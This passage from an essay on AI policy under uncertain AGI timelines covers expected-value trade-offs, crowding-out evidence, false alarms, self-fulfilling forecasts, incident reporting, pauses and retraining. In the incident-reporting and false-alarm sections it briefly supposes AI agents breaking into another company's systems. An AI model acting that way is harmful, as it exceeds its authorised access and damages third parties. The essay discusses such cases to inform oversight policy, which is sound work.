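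Sarma and colleagues also warn that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any spending. This happens when officials judge each measure as if it were the only one. In the example, the first measure cuts the loss from 100 to 40. A second that costs 5 and removes 60% of the remaining loss saves only 24, so it is worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 21%. A third like it saves 9.6 and needs a probability above 52%. Officials who approve all three because each alone would be worth its cost at 8% have counted most of the same loss three times.

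### Does superintelligence crowd out present harms?

Governments have limited money, staff and parliamentary time, and O'Shaughnessy worried that a focus on superintelligence would divert them from problems people already have. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which covered only models more powerful than any that existed and largely exempted products already on sale. He also argued that treating AI as a security matter moves decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* criticises, complained about talk of doomsday. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate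 problems.

Shrishak and Birhane, two of the scientists who objected to Ursula von der Leyen's prediction, tried to show the harm done by "policymaking by speculation". They cite the EU's aim of tripling its data centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. They also cite a European Commission project on generative AI that will cost about €7 million over three years. The electricity use and spending are real, but a government might accept them even for AI that only drafts letters and summarises reports. Blaming forecasts of AGI would require evidence that the Commission would have spent the money differently without them.

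The best direct test concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater than their concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

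Legislatures have more difficulty attending to two issues at once than individual readers do, so *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention as an open question. No published study appears to have measured it. Researchers could compare how congressional committees spent their time before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026.

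Government action so far suggests that attention to superintelligence crowds out other issues only to a limited extent. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful models, and the White House's March 2026 proposals dealt with present concerns such as electricity costs. Crowding out is more plausible over short periods. When the House had four working days left before the midterm elections, spending one on superintelligence would have left three for everything else.

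Campaigners also have a reason to keep talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

### False alarms

If campaigners repeatedly raise alarms that turn out to be unreasonable, people may stop listening to later warnings. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this the "cry wolf" effect and warns that it could make any discussion of AI's threat to humanity look inflammatory. The paper does not measure the effect, but a senior Democrat described something similar when telling Axios that extreme predictions usually undermine the people who make them.

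A correct warning often looks like a false alarm. If the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, the chance that five years pass without one is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A government that stopped listening after five quiet years would therefore, more likely than not, dismiss a forecaster whose 10% estimate was correct.

Forecasters can protect themselves by giving probabilities and publishing their revisions, but people tend to remember the date, as newspapers did with *AI 2027*. Governments can protect themselves better by choosing measures they can defend even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong. Hiring inspectors because AI agents have already broken into another company's systems would still be justified if 2028 turned out to be an ordinary year, but halting an industry because superintelligence was expected that year would not.

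### Forecasts that help cause what they predict

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Chipmakers began to use this trend, known as Moore's law, as a target. Their trade association built technology roadmaps around it, and companies invested to keep up because they expected their competitors to do so. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". They think forecasts of AGI could work the same way, by attracting money and talent that bring AGI closer.

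A forecast can also frighten a rival country. Leicht argues that fear of an adversary's coming technological advance has often fuelled escalation, and his examples include Japan and Russia in 1904, Germany in 1914 and the Manhattan Project. If American officials announce that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, Chinese officials have a reason to speed up their own work, even if they previously doubted the claim.

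It is unclear how much forecasts have driven investment so far. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT impressed people, so they invested in AI, and the faster development then made others worry. Moore's law also held only because engineers kept finding ways to make components smaller, which shared belief alone could not have achieved.

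Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If a warning about 2027 persuades governments to slow development, AGI will arrive later. A government should therefore ask forecasters for at least two dates, one for continued racing and one for an agreed slowdown. A single date makes AGI's arrival seem beyond the government's control, although the government's own decisions may change the timing.

### Sorting policies by how much they depend on timing

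Sarma and colleagues propose a middle course: officials should sort policies by how much they depend on timing. Some policies are useful on any timeline, such as building government expertise, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on a particular timeline, and officials should admit this and decide in advance what evidence would change their minds.

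Different kinds of policy should rest on different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, and help for workers should respond to layoffs and wages. Support for research and innovation should continue steadily, since stopping and restarting it with each new forecast wastes money.

A meeting at the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 reached similar conclusions. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and campaign groups attended, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad agreement on "no-regrets" actions, those worth taking even without a confident forecast. The Federation's own list of options includes independent testing, war games and a coordination centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Federation also recommends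 watching for particular abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, instead of waiting for someone to declare that AGI has arrived. The Future of Life Institute co-hosted and funded the meeting, but most of the options would also appeal to people who don't support the institute's proposed ban on superintelligence.

People who disagree about much else support several of these measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides back independent audits, whistleblower protections, and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that if AI began to improve rapidly, it would be dangerous for a company to keep this secret.

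Triggers are hard to use in practice. Sarma and colleagues give one example of AI automating more than half of AI research. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, and a company could argue either that this meets the threshold or that it falls far short. Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy, and nobody can fully foresee what the right response will be.

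A sensible compromise is to make a review automatic but leave the response open. For example, a law could require a named official to publish a review within 60 days of public models reaching a time horizon of one work-month. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, models would reach that threshold around September 2027. The official could decide to change nothing but would have to explain why.

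A government that takes only no-regrets measures, meaning those worth taking under every forecast, can miss more valuable ones. Suppose one measure pays for itself whatever happens and would also reduce a possible loss by 10, while another costs 20 and would reduce the loss by 80. The government would take only the first. If the probability of the loss is 40%, the first has an expected net benefit of 4 and the second has one of 12. No-regrets measures are a good place to start, but they may be far too small if the more alarming forecasts are right.

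### Incident reporting

Incident reporting depends least on when AGI arrives. Officials who learn that an AI agent has broken into another company's systems can warn others and look for the cause, whether AGI is two years away or forty. The reports would also improve the forecasts by giving outsiders evidence of failures that companies can now choose not to make public.

The main choice is whether to require companies to report or trust them to do so voluntarily. California and New York require it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests secure channels through which companies could report concerning behaviour "without fear of unclear or punitive responses". Companies might then disclose more near misses, but they could also use the channel to avoid embarrassment. A government could do both, by requiring reports of serious harm and protecting voluntary reports of near misses. Either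 way, it needs staff who can understand the reports and act on them quickly, and the scheme would probably fail first for lack of them.

### A pause

The case for a pause depends much more on timing. Suppose a one-year pause costs 20 in delayed products. If every leading country joins and researchers use the year well, the pause reduces a loss of 100 by 30, so it is worthwhile if the loss is more than 67% likely. If one country pauses alone, the reduction might be only 10, which would not justify the pause even if the loss were certain. In this example, other countries' participation matters more than timing.

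A larger loss can reverse the result. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, AI raises growth to 30% a year, but a government should still refuse to develop it if the chance of immediate extinction is 0.28% or more. The model assumes that extra wealth matters less as people get richer, so even enormous growth can't compensate for much risk. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would rule out development. Nobody can reliably tell 0.28% from 0.38%, which is a good reason not to base either a pause or a refusal to pause on this calculation.

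Governments can build the ability to pause AI development before deciding whether to use it. This requires inspectors, ways to verify what a data centre is doing, and draft agreements with China, all of which take time to prepare and would be valuable whether danger appeared in 2028 or 2045. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for roughly this. The decision to pause would still have to come early, however. In a rapid takeoff, a government that waited for proof that AI had automated research might have only months to negotiate, and the proof might exist only inside a company. People who expect such a takeoff therefore have a coherent reason to want a pause before the evidence is clear, but justifying one requires much more confidence in their forecast than justifying incident reporting does.

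### Retraining schemes

Retraining could come years late if governments wait for layoffs before setting it up, even though it seems the easiest measure to postpone because they can watch the employment figures. Suppose a new scheme takes a year to legislate, two years to set up and another year to teach its first students. If the government starts when layoffs rise in 2030, the first graduates look for work in 2034. If colleges and funding rules are ready beforehand and the government only has to release the money, they finish in 2031. Sarma and colleagues recommend building retraining capacity early for this reason, along with better unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs.

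Deciding in advance what to teach is harder. A government that had expanded programming courses in 2022 would have trained people for one of the occupations where young workers' job prospects have since worsened. Paying for short courses that colleges can change each year would be safer than committing to a list of future jobs.

Retraining also works best if AI progresses slowly. In the Asterisk essay, both sides expect that people whose tasks AI takes over will probably be able to switch to others until a strong form of AGI exists. After that, AI would also be better than people at learning new tasks, and it might take over paralegal work before a laid-off accountant could finish retraining for it. Income support would help the accountant whether AI progressed slowly or quickly, so a government that is unsure when strong AGI will arrive should make sure it can expand income support quickly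 before it greatly expands retraining.
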